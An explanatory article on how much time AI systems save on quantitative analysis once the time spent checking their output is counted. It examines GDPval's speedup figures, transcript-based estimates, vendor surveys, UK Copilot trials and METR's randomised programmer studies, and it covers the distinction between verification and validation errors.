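# How much time AI saves on quantitative analysis once checking is counted, and how to check AI-built models

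## What counts as time saved, and what counts as checking?

Quantitative analysis turns data and assumptions into numbers that help people make decisions, such as how much money a ministry can promise its schools or which charity should get a grant. Most of it happens in spreadsheets and short programs, and until recently a person wrote every formula. AI systems (language models such as Claude and GPT, and the agents companies build on them for longer tasks) can now turn a written request into a working spreadsheet or forecast within minutes.

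Part of that apparently enormous saving is real, but somebody still has to check whether the draft is right, and many published figures for time saved leave out the checking. Estimating the true saving requires first deciding which minutes to count and what to compare them with.

### Models, and the systems that write them

A quantitative model is a spreadsheet, program or set of equations that turns data and assumptions into numbers for a decision. This broad definition is close to the one in *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's handbook on producing reliable analysis. *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for government data staff, applies the handbook's checks even to "back-of-napkin-type calculations". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, uses a narrower definition. It covers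 complex methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theory and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The broader definition is more useful here because mistakes in simple arithmetic can be expensive.

Each year, for example, England's Department for Education forecasts whether the funding it plans to announce for schools will fit the national budget. According to Wyman (2023), *Independent review to assess the error made*, officials multiply the planned funding per pupil in each local authority by the number of pupils they expect there, add up the results and compare the total with the money available. The total is roughly £60 billion.

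A cost-effectiveness spreadsheet involves more judgement. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and funds global health programmes, builds such spreadsheets to estimate how much good a grant will do. For a campaign that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets, the answer depends partly on how many people would have got a net anyway. Nobody can look that number up, so an analyst has to estimate it from whatever surveys and trials exist.

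"Model" can mean a quantitative model or an AI such as Claude or GPT, so a sentence like "the model made an error" is ambiguous here. "AI system" is a clearer name for the AI that does the drafting. An AI-built model is a quantitative model whose formulas, code or assumptions came mainly from an AI system.

### Where the minutes go

Someone who hands a task to an AI system first has to specify what question the model should answer, from which data, and over what period. Then they wait for the draft and check it. If they find something wrong, they fix it by hand or with another request, and usually have to check again. Any errors they miss stay in the finished work and take up time later, often somebody else's.

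Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, puts these stages into one line. Call the minutes of specifying P, of waiting L and of checking V. Let q be the chance that the draft is defective, s the chance that checking finds the defect, and R the minutes it takes to repair. The expected time on the clock is then

T = P + L + V + q × s × R

Even if an AI system never made a mistake, the first three terms would remain for as long as people kept checking its work. The formula leaves out defects that checking misses. Such a defect occurs with probability q × (1 − s), and its consequences come after the measured time has ended.

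Specifying the task is easy to overlook because it feels like thinking rather than work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that this work would remain even if checking were fully automatic, since a test that can separate right answers from wrong ones doesn't determine what to ask for. For example, someone still has to decide whether a forecast should cover one year or five.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, labelled screen recordings of experienced programmers in steps of about ten seconds to measure the time spent on each stage. With the tools of early 2025, the programmers spent 4% of their time waiting for the AI system and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. The 9% is only a rough measure of checking, because it includes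 some repair and leaves out testing and debugging, which were labelled separately.

Checking here means all the work of finding out whether a draft is right, whether a person or an AI does it. It includes a colleague's review and a review by a second AI system. The AI review may cost money rather than take up anyone's time, and Lijo records money separately because the value of an hour in money differs between workplaces.

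Estimates of time saved tend to leave out checking that nobody records. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made teaching material in a university course, recommends that course teams log the checking time for each item and count it in staff workloads. Otherwise, tutors on insecure contracts do the checking unpaid, and the department reports an efficiency gain.

### Two kinds of error

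Checking has two parts, and someone who is good at one may not be good at the other. Verification means checking whether the model computes what its maker intended. Validation means checking whether the model is a sound basis for the decision it serves. GiveWell's public list of its own mistakes includes a clear example of a failure in each.

In November 2018 GiveWell used a spreadsheet to work out how much a large funder should grant to each of GiveWell's recommended charities. In a sheet that gathered figures from several others, staff had counted one funding gap twice. As a result, the recommendation for Deworm the World, a charity programme, was $10.4 million instead of $10.3 million. This is a verification error, because everyone agreed on what the sheet was supposed to add up and it didn't do that. Comparing the sheet with its sources would have revealed the mistake, but it was the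 charity that found it and told GiveWell.

The validation error concerned bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's analysts had assumed, based on trials about thirty years old, that only 5% of people would get a net from somewhere other than the campaign. More recent evidence suggested perhaps 25–50% for children under three. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) explains that campaigns look cost-effective partly because they greatly increase the number of people with nets. If many families would have had nets anyway, the campaign achieves less, and GiveWell thought the correction could lower its estimate of cost-effectiveness by 15–30%.

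Reading the formulas would not have exposed that, because every cell could be correct and the answer still badly wrong. The doubt came from a deliberate effort to find flaws in the organisation's own research, and from conversations with malaria experts and the people who run the programmes.

Banks use these terms differently. In the Federal Reserve's guidance, "validation" includes both finding errors and judging whether a model suits its use, so a bank's figure for validation costs covers both.

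Lijo defines a defect as anything the owner of the task would send back on noticing it. Wrong figures and made-up citations are defects. A clumsy colour scheme usually isn't, though that depends on the owner. An escaped defect is one that is still there when the work is handed over. Both of GiveWell's mistakes were escaped defects, and one of them remained for years.

### Two analysts and one faulty draft

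Lijo uses a thought experiment to show why escaped defects, the errors left in finished work, have to be reported alongside the time spent. Two analysts each need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes both errors and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes with both errors still in the brief.

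Measured by time alone, the careful analyst saved 56 minutes and the careless one saved 84. This measure records when the analyst handed over the work but not how good it was, so skipping a check always counts as time saved. A team that measures only minutes will therefore find that its fastest people and most impressive AI results are the ones with the least checking.

Lijo suggests counting everyone's time instead, because some of the time the analyst appears to save is passed on to whoever discovers the mistake. On this view, the careless analyst saved 28 minutes but left two wrong figures for others to find. If finding and undoing them takes other people more than 28 minutes, the shortcut has lost time overall, and a couple of emails and a corrected brief could easily take that long. If nobody ever relies on the two figures, six minutes was a sensible amount of time to spend. How much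 checking is worth doing depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which timing the analyst doesn't measure either.

The gross time saving is the reduction in time to a first draft. The net time saving is the reduction in total time, including specifying, waiting, checking and repair, compared with unaided work of the same standard. The careless analyst's 84 minutes are not a net saving, because the brief is not yet of the same standard as unaided work. The careful analyst's 56 minutes are a net saving only if the brief that takes 90 minutes by hand is as reliable as the one that took 34.

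### Comparing like with like

People can easily forget that condition. Mistakes in hand-built spreadsheets are common, and people made both of GiveWell's errors, but it is tempting to assume that work done by hand is correct.

People also built the English schools forecast that went wrong in 2023. The February pupil forecast still listed Cumbria, a local authority due to be abolished on 1 April, while the officials' code was already set up for the two authorities that would replace it. Because the names did not match, the calculation left out all the area's pupils, and the estimated cost came out £370 million, or 0.62%, too low. Officials had been expecting pupil numbers to fall, so the low total did not alarm them. Later checks included a second run of the calculation, but Wyman found that they relied on the inputs being correct. The department published its figures in July and had to issue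 new ones in October. An internal inquiry followed, and then Wyman's. Timing only the building of the model would have missed the time spent on the correction and the inquiries.

Good practice requires analysis to be checked whether or not AI was used. The Government Analysis Function states that "All analysis shall be assured", and reserves the word "shall" for requirements that hold in all circumstances. Someone other than the analyst must do some of the assurance, even for quick or simple work, but the effort should match the stakes.

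It follows that an AI system should answer only for the checking it adds. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), writes of a "verification tax" and defines net productivity as the time saved in generating a draft minus the time spent making sure that it can be trusted. Taken literally, that formula bills the AI system for all the checking, including what the hand-built version would have needed. Some invented but plausible numbers, in hours, show how much this can matter:

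| Stage | By hand | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the draft | 7 | – |
| Specifying and waiting | – | 0.75 |
| Checking | 2.5 | 4 |
| Repair | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5.75 |

The gross saving is 6.25 hours. Subtracting all five hours of checking and repair leaves 1.25 hours, but the hand-built model would have needed three of those five hours too. The AI system added two hours, so the net saving is 4.25 hours, more than three times the figure from the literal formula.

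Frey has good reason to expect the extra checking time to be large in many cases. People who check a draft they did not write have to reconstruct its reasoning, whereas the author of a hand-built model already knows why each formula is there. But AI drafts could also need less checking than human ones if they had fewer errors, so the difference has to be measured.

The same rule prevents overstating the time AI saves. An unchecked AI draft is not equivalent to a hand-built model that two people have reviewed, so the hours spent on each aren't comparable. But if a team that never reviewed its spreadsheets starts to because an AI system now writes them, its hours may go up while its work improves. Counting the new hours only as time lost to AI would ignore that improvement.

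Lijo's remedy is to compare work done with and without the AI system on two measures. The first is the share of time saved, which is 1 minus the ratio of average time with the system to average time without it. The second is the difference in the share of finished pieces that contain a defect. An auditor who does not know which pieces had AI help looks for defects after the work is done. The auditor will miss some, but if they miss the same share in both groups, the measured difference shrinks and no false difference appears. An auditor who is better at spotting typical human slips than typical AI ones is a more serious problem, because that can bias the comparison.

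Becker and colleagues made part of this comparison. Programmers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and the researchers counted the time spent before and after a colleague's review in both groups. Much everyday evidence has no such comparison. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) reports that each AI-written critique of its research took about 75 minutes of human input. In a forum comment on the project, Brendan Phillips acknowledged that GiveWell had not rigorously compared this with having researchers go through the literature themselves. He thought the AI critiques were worth the time on subjects GiveWell had studied little, such as syphilis treatment, but not on bed nets, which it had studied a great deal. He may well be right, but we can't calculate the time saved without knowing how long the same work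 would have taken without AI.

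## Which published time-savings figures leave checking out?

Several of the best-known figures for time saved are based on estimates, because timing people on the same work with and without AI is slow and expensive. One method compares an AI system's running time with the hours that experts say a task takes. Another uses an AI system to read transcripts of finished work and estimate how long people would have needed without help. Both methods cover far more work than an experiment could, but they leave out some or all of the time spent checking.

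### The hundredfold speedup

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of tasks for testing AI systems on professional work. Experienced people in 44 occupations, including accountants and financial analysts, based the tasks on their own jobs. The work produced includes spreadsheets, slides and reports. Graders from the same occupation compared the AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

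OpenAI's announcement *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) claims that leading systems can complete these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". In the next sentence, OpenAI explains that this counts only running time, not the human oversight, iteration and integration that a real workplace needs.

Running time is a poor measure of how useful a system is. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, reports the speedup for four OpenAI systems calculated in three ways. The first counts only running time, and the other two also count the time an expert spends reviewing each draft.

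| AI system | Drafts that graders preferred to the expert's | Running time only | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o, which had the shortest running time of the four models, was the slowest once review was included. An expert who used it would have finished later than one who worked alone, because seven out of eight of its drafts were not good enough to keep.

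### Where the hundredfold went

The calculation for GPT-5 uses three averages from 220 tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand, GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to draft it, and an expert takes 109 minutes to review the draft. The experts estimated the 404 minutes themselves, and others in their occupation checked the estimates. The 109 minutes come from software that logged how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it.

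Suppose an expert asks GPT-5 for one draft and reviews it. If the draft isn't better than what an expert would have made, which happens 61% of the time, the expert throws it away and does the whole task by hand. The average time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes out of nearly seven hours, a speedup of 1.12x. An expert who instead keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough will need about 2.6 drafts on average. At 113.5 minutes each, this takes about 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39x.

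Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would still spend 113.5 minutes per task. Lijo points out that this limits the speedup to 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6x. Producing the drafts instantly would only raise the limit to 3.7x.

GPT-5's speedup in this workflow is therefore between 1.1x and 3.6x, depending mostly on what happens to the drafts that fail. The calculation's assumption that analysts redo them from scratch is harsh, because an analyst who receives a good spreadsheet with one broken sheet will normally fix that sheet. The calculation also counts a draft as a failure when graders thought it exactly as good as the expert's.

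Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate the AI drafts that had lost to a human's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was acceptable but weaker, and in 23% of ratings the new expert preferred the AI system's version. If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speedup would rise to 2.2x. Some of that extra speed would come from accepting weaker work, so not all of it would be a net saving.

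The review time is uncertain too. Graders had to rank at least two pieces of work and write down their reasons, which probably takes longer than reviewing a single draft. But they also had an expert's answer for comparison, which someone checking a new financial model wouldn't have. The calculation also treats review as perfect, although nobody measured how many errors the graders missed.

The calculation also overstates the speedup by allowing no time for writing the tasks' detailed instructions. That detail was useful, because GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. Another omission understates the speedup: the calculation assumes that nobody reviews the expert's own work. A fairer comparison would have a colleague spend the same 109 minutes reviewing every piece the expert made by hand, including those redone after a failed draft. GPT-5's one-try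 speedup would then be 1.20x instead of 1.12x, and the upper limit would be 4.5x, still far below 100x.

### Better drafts, same review

GPT-5's 39% is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Both scores include ties, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39%, but they show a large improvement.

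If an expert accepted 84.9% of drafts and all the other numbers stayed the same, the average task would take about 175 minutes, a speedup of 2.3x, roughly double GPT-5's. The speedup still could not exceed 3.6x, because a better draft does not shorten the review unless the reviewer decides to check less.

OpenAI put the running-time advantage at more than 11x for GPT-5.2, down from 100x. If the work still takes 404 minutes by hand, a draft could take as long as 37 minutes. The speedup limit for someone who waits for the draft would then drop to about 2.8x, though most people would do something else in the meantime.

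Artificial Analysis' newer *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's tasks to compare AI systems. It covers their cost and the number of steps they take, but not the time a person needs to check the result. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues repeat that AI combined with expert review can save time, but they report no new measurement. The best available figure for review time is therefore still the 109 minutes from 2025, when the drafts were considerably worse.

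### Estimating time from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 real conversations from the company's chat service. Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, which nobody checked by timing the work, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

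Anthropic's figure includes some checking, because Anthropic told Claude to allow for the time users spent reading and reviewing its answers, and running code elsewhere if that was directly relevant. But Claude could only guess at these times from the text of the conversation. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not account for work outside the chat, including the time people spend validating what Claude produced. Most checking of a spreadsheet probably happens outside the chat, after the user has downloaded the file and opened it next to the source data.

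Even a little uncounted checking time would reduce the savings substantially. An 80% reduction on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking the result, the saving falls to 47%, and with an hour of checking it falls to 13%. In the most extreme example in Anthropic's report, users completed curriculum development tasks in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours by hand. A teacher could hardly read that much material in 11 minutes, and checking it would take longer.

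Anthropic tested whether Claude can estimate how long work takes by giving it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 programming tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a respectable result, since the developers knew the code and Claude didn't. But the correlation only measures how well Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, and its estimates tended to be too high overall. The test also didn't cover Claude's estimates of the time users spent working with it, which is where any checking time would be left out.

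Anthropic noted that randomised trials had typically found smaller savings, of 14% to 56%, and sometimes a loss of time. It suggested that the difference might be due to the extra work of refining Claude's output, or to the trials' use of older AI systems.

Anthropic used its 80% figure to project that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. In January 2026 it revised the projection to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude again did the judging, this time on two million transcripts. When other software sent the requests, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. The projected gain fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and then to between 0.6 and 0.8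 when Anthropic also allowed for essential parts of a job that AI can't speed up.

Removing the gains from failed tasks improved on the first projection, which had in effect counted failed drafts as finished work. But the revised projection still leaves out the time people spend finding out which tasks failed.

### Counting only the minutes when someone types

In February 2026 METR applied Anthropic's method to its own staff. A researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from seven colleagues who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during January. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. To measure the staff's own time from the transcripts, the researcher divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. On this measure, Claude Code made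 the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, depending on the person.

This method improves on Anthropic's by taking the time spent with AI from a record of what people did. But the record contains only what they typed. Reading the agent's code for forty minutes without sending a message adds nothing to the total, and typing a single "yes" adds ten minutes. The method can therefore overestimate or underestimate the time spent, and it entirely misses long stretches of reading without messages, which is how people do much of their checking.

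Undetected mistakes also make the result look better. The researcher told GPT-5 to treat a request as successful if the user moved on without complaining, so work with an error that nobody noticed counted as a success.

In one transcript, a staff member asked the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification and sent only two messages. GPT-5 estimated that an engineer would have needed 785 minutes without AI, which made the task 196 times faster with it. That speedup implies about four minutes of human time. Nobody can check 23 evaluations that quickly, so either the person barely checked them or the checking happened outside the recorded time.

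METR describes its figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several other reasons. People give an agent work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member looked back at eight pieces of finished work and found that about half would not have existed without AI. GPT-5's estimates were usually higher than the staff's own, though the researcher could compare them on only 34 transcripts. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup for a few days, and all gave lower figures than the calculation produced. METR's earlier randomised study of programmers found a slowdown, though with the tools of early 2025.

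### How the caveat gets lost

These figures are defensible as measures of things other than net time saved. Running time shows how much work an AI system could produce, which matters where a computer can test the results automatically. Transcripts show what people use AI for in more ordinary jobs than any experiment could cover. METR's researcher mainly wanted to tell whether people are working at their old speed or are ten or a hundred times faster, and a rough method is good enough for that.

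All three organisations also said that their figures leave things out. In the conference version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warned that others could misuse their results to make "premature claims about job replacement".

OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that the hundredfold figure left out human oversight, but did not say how much oversight would reduce it. A reader who took the warning seriously might reasonably have guessed that the true figure was 50x, or perhaps 10x. According to the company's own paper, including an expert's review reduced the speedup to between 1.12x and 1.39x.

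Many readers probably never saw the warning. Marketing AI Institute's headline, *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper*, presented a measurement of running time as a claim about work. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the hundredfold claim but briefly explained directly below it, under the words "Yes, but", that the figure did not include the cost of human input.

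OpenAI gave the smaller figure for GPT-5.2 in a sentence saying that the system was more than 11 times as fast as experts and could therefore help "when paired with human oversight". Constellation Research's *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work* quoted the part about speed but again left out the part about oversight.

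## How much of the saving does checking consume in practice?

OpenAI's figure for review time came from graders in an experiment, and the transcript studies missed most of the checking because it happened outside the chat. Other researchers have surveyed workers about how long they spend checking AI output, or timed them while they worked. The surveys get most of the press coverage, but they are the weakest evidence, and software vendors paid for several of them.

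### Surveys by companies that sell software

Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, reports in *Beyond Productivity* that employees lose 37% of the time AI saves them to fixing poor output. For the report, Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 full-time staff online in November 2025 at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. Half were directors or above, and all used AI or came across it in their daily work.

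Respondents estimated how many hours a week AI saved them on their own tasks and how many hours they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting low-quality AI output they had received from others. Workday used the midpoints of the answer ranges to total the hours saved and the hours lost, then divided the hours lost by the hours saved.

The 37% therefore doesn't measure checking. It leaves out the time people spend checking their own drafts, which is most of what an analyst with a new AI-built spreadsheet has to do. If a manager spends a morning going through her own AI-drafted forecast and finds nothing wrong, that morning adds nothing to the figure. The calculation still makes some sense across a whole company, because work that saves one person time can leave someone else with errors to fix.

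Workday also gives two incompatible accounts of how the employees with the most repair work check AI output. In one place, 77% of them check it more rigorously than human work, and in another, 77% check it with the same rigour or more. The difference matters because only extra rigour reduces the time AI saves. In its press release, Workday blames the lost time on "generic tools", but it sells specialised ones and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

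Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 desk-based staff and 400 senior executives in the United States and Britain for Foxit, which sells document software. Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* reports that the executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and said they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output, a net saving of 16 minutes. The desk-based staff reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes on review, a net loss of 14 minutes.

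In February 2026, the research company IDC interviewed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers and influencers at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. Sage, which sells accounting software, commissioned the interviews. The headline figure in Sage's press release, *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026), is nearly 13 hours a week spent "reconstructing, validating, and defending AI outputs". Of the respondents, 48% put the figure at 15 hours or more, and 19% at 30 hours or more.

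Those numbers are hard to reconcile. If the people who reported between 15 and 30 hours averaged 20, and those who reported 30 or more averaged 35, everyone else would have to average only about an hour of checking a week for the overall mean to be 13 hours. Another Sage release about the same research, *Finance leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), says that 62% of the organisations still work manually or with fixed rules. Their finance teams seem unlikely to have enough AI output to fill 13 hours of checking a week.

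Sage gives no matching figure for hours saved, so readers can't calculate from its release what share of the saving checking consumes. Respondents guessed at part of that share. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 26% thought working out how an AI system reached its conclusions used up more than a quarter of the expected gain, and 22% thought it used up more than half. Sage promotes its own AI as easy to explain and trace, so it benefits if customers worry about time lost this way.

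### Why the hours can't be subtracted

Foxit's net saving of 16 minutes a week is correct only if the executives left out checking time when they said AI saves them 4.6 hours. They may instead have meant that they finish 4.6 hours earlier after checking everything. In that case, subtracting the checking time counts it twice, and the net saving is the full 4.6 hours.

Foxit also subtracts time that the executives would have spent on review without AI. If that was half of their 4 hours and 20 minutes of review, the net saving would be almost two and a half hours.

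Even if everyone understood the question the same way, the result would be fragile, because it is a small difference between two large guesses. If the executives' true savings were 10% lower than they reported, the 16-minute gain would become a 12-minute loss.

People's estimates of how much time AI saves can be wrong by much more than 10%. In the randomised study by Becker and colleagues, programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. METR (2025) thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

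Workers' estimates of how much AI helps also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly researchers, academics and programmers, how AI had changed their work around March 2026. The median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but that it increased the value of what they produced to only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording.

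People can accurately report a large speedup from AI even when it saves them little time. With AI, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and lost little, so counting the two days as time saved would overstate the saving.

METR had reason to suspect that even the value estimates were too high. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could see their work publicly, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample also leaned towards people interested in the subject.

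The surveys are reasonable evidence that many office workers spend time checking AI output and find the checking burdensome, but we can't work out from them how much of the saving is left.

### Time saved without extra output

The economists Suh and Oh (2026) asked their questions more carefully in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. The Bank of Korea funded their survey of 5,512 workers, chosen and weighted to represent the Korean workforce. Each person listed their main tasks and said how AI had changed the weekly hours for each one, rather than giving one overall estimate of time saved.

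In Suh and Oh's survey, people who had used AI at work in the previous week reported saving 3.8% of their working time on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. That is less than half of what Foxit's staff claimed before subtracting checking time. About half of the users reported saving almost no time. Problem-solving and data analysis was among the tasks with the largest savings, at 11.8%. Suh and Oh did not ask about checking separately, but the reported savings should already account for it if people were thinking of the whole task.

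The survey also asked people to rate their output, with their level before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spend the time they save on leisure at work. Workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied even when their output stayed flat, which fits that explanation.

Another possible explanation is that both answers are rough guesses, and the errors in them hide a real relationship. Some answers do look odd. For example, 36% of users said their output had fallen, and four in ten of those put it down to not being used to the tools.

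The 0.008 also doesn't prove that the savings are false, because someone who does the same work in less time has saved time without producing more. The result matters more to an employer who multiplies hours saved by hourly wages and expects extra analysis worth that amount.

### Copilot in the British civil service

Between October 2024 and March 2025, two British government departments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds an AI assistant into Word, Excel, Outlook and other Office programs. The larger trial, at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), mostly concerned emails, meeting notes and searching for documents. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After adjusting for differences in jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated an average saving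 of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The users were volunteers or colleagues' nominees, and they estimated their own times, so the adjustment can't remove all of the bias. In interviews, users said they consistently reviewed and edited what Copilot wrote. They also found that it handled complex datasets and charts poorly in Excel, so 19 minutes is a poor guide to the saving on a financial model.

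The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial but came closer to measuring analytical work. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences and analysed diaries from 300 users, most of whom kept them for a week in November 2024. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) first estimated an average saving of 2 hours per data analysis task. The average fell to 1.7 hours when the department counted the time people had spent as a loss where they had not used Copilot's output. It fell to 0.6 hours when the department also counted as a loss the time spent on tasks that people had taken on only because they had Copilot.

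The department's corrections for drafts nobody used and work nobody would otherwise have done removed 70% of the reported saving on data analysis. The second correction is harsh, since an extra analysis may be worth having, but it is appropriate for estimating how much sooner the existing work will be finished. The diaries covered only 47 data analysis tasks with usable times. In about 15% of reported cases, the user either had not checked the output or thought the checking was not comparable with normal work.

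The department's researchers also watched people work, because the department did not fully trust the diaries. Eleven civil servants took part, six with Copilot and five without, but only three from each group did the Excel task. They analysed a made-up dataset and then presented the results on a slide for senior staff, sharing their screens and thinking aloud. A second analyst scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot.

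| | With Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis, average time | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Excel analysis, accuracy out of 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Slide, average time | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Slide, accuracy out of 5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The Excel analysis took 22% longer with Copilot and produced worse results. This contradicts the diaries, in which users believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Across both tasks, however, people with Copilot took about 36 minutes and the others took 39. A manager who measured only the total time would have recorded an 8% saving and missed the sharp drop in the slides' accuracy.

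These numbers are weak evidence because each group had only three people. If one of the Copilot users had been 13 minutes slower than the others for some unrelated reason, that alone would account for the whole gap on the Excel task. The department warned that the participants may have differed in skill. The sessions took place in February and March 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The hand-made analyses also scored only 2.7 out of 5.

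### Randomised trials with programmers

In all of the evidence so far, people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and may use it on different tasks. Random assignment solves this problem. The most detailed randomised evidence on checking concerns programmers. Their work resembles spreadsheet modelling in that a small slip can spoil the result, but it is still software work, and analysts may fare better or worse.

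Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging about two hours each, with AI allowed on 136 and not allowed on the other 110. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

Checking accounts for only part of the slowdown. At the same rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the programmers' time in the screen recordings, or about 11 of those 119 minutes. Without this work, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes. The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI systems generated, so they also spent time requesting and waiting for a lot of code that they discarded.

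The programmers knew their code extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown, and they thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. On that reasoning, an analyst who maintains a ministry's ten-year-old funding model is closer to the programmers' situation than one who starts a new forecast in an empty workbook.

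Lijo reanalysed the study's public data and found a slowdown of 19% on a typical task and 24% in total hours. The 19% figure gives short and long tasks equal weight. Total hours, which are what a manager pays for, rose more because times with AI varied more and a few very slow tasks add a lot to the total. Without adjustment, the gap in total hours is 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were by chance somewhat harder.

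Lijo also showed that we can learn little about individual tasks from the average. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. With a stricter statistical method for small groups, the interval around the 19% just includes zero.

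METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more capable tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals were wide, from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new group.

By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the experiment, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks because a coin flip might require them to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. The experiment therefore lost the programmers and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

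METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup and called the data only very weak evidence of how large the speedup was. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers and arrived at a 20% speedup. Its author chose values that favoured a large speedup, to see how much these omissions might matter, and did not present the result as a best guess.

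Measuring time had become harder too. Programmers now often start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, and some found it difficult to say how long either task had taken. An analyst who answers emails while an AI system builds a spreadsheet will have the same trouble.

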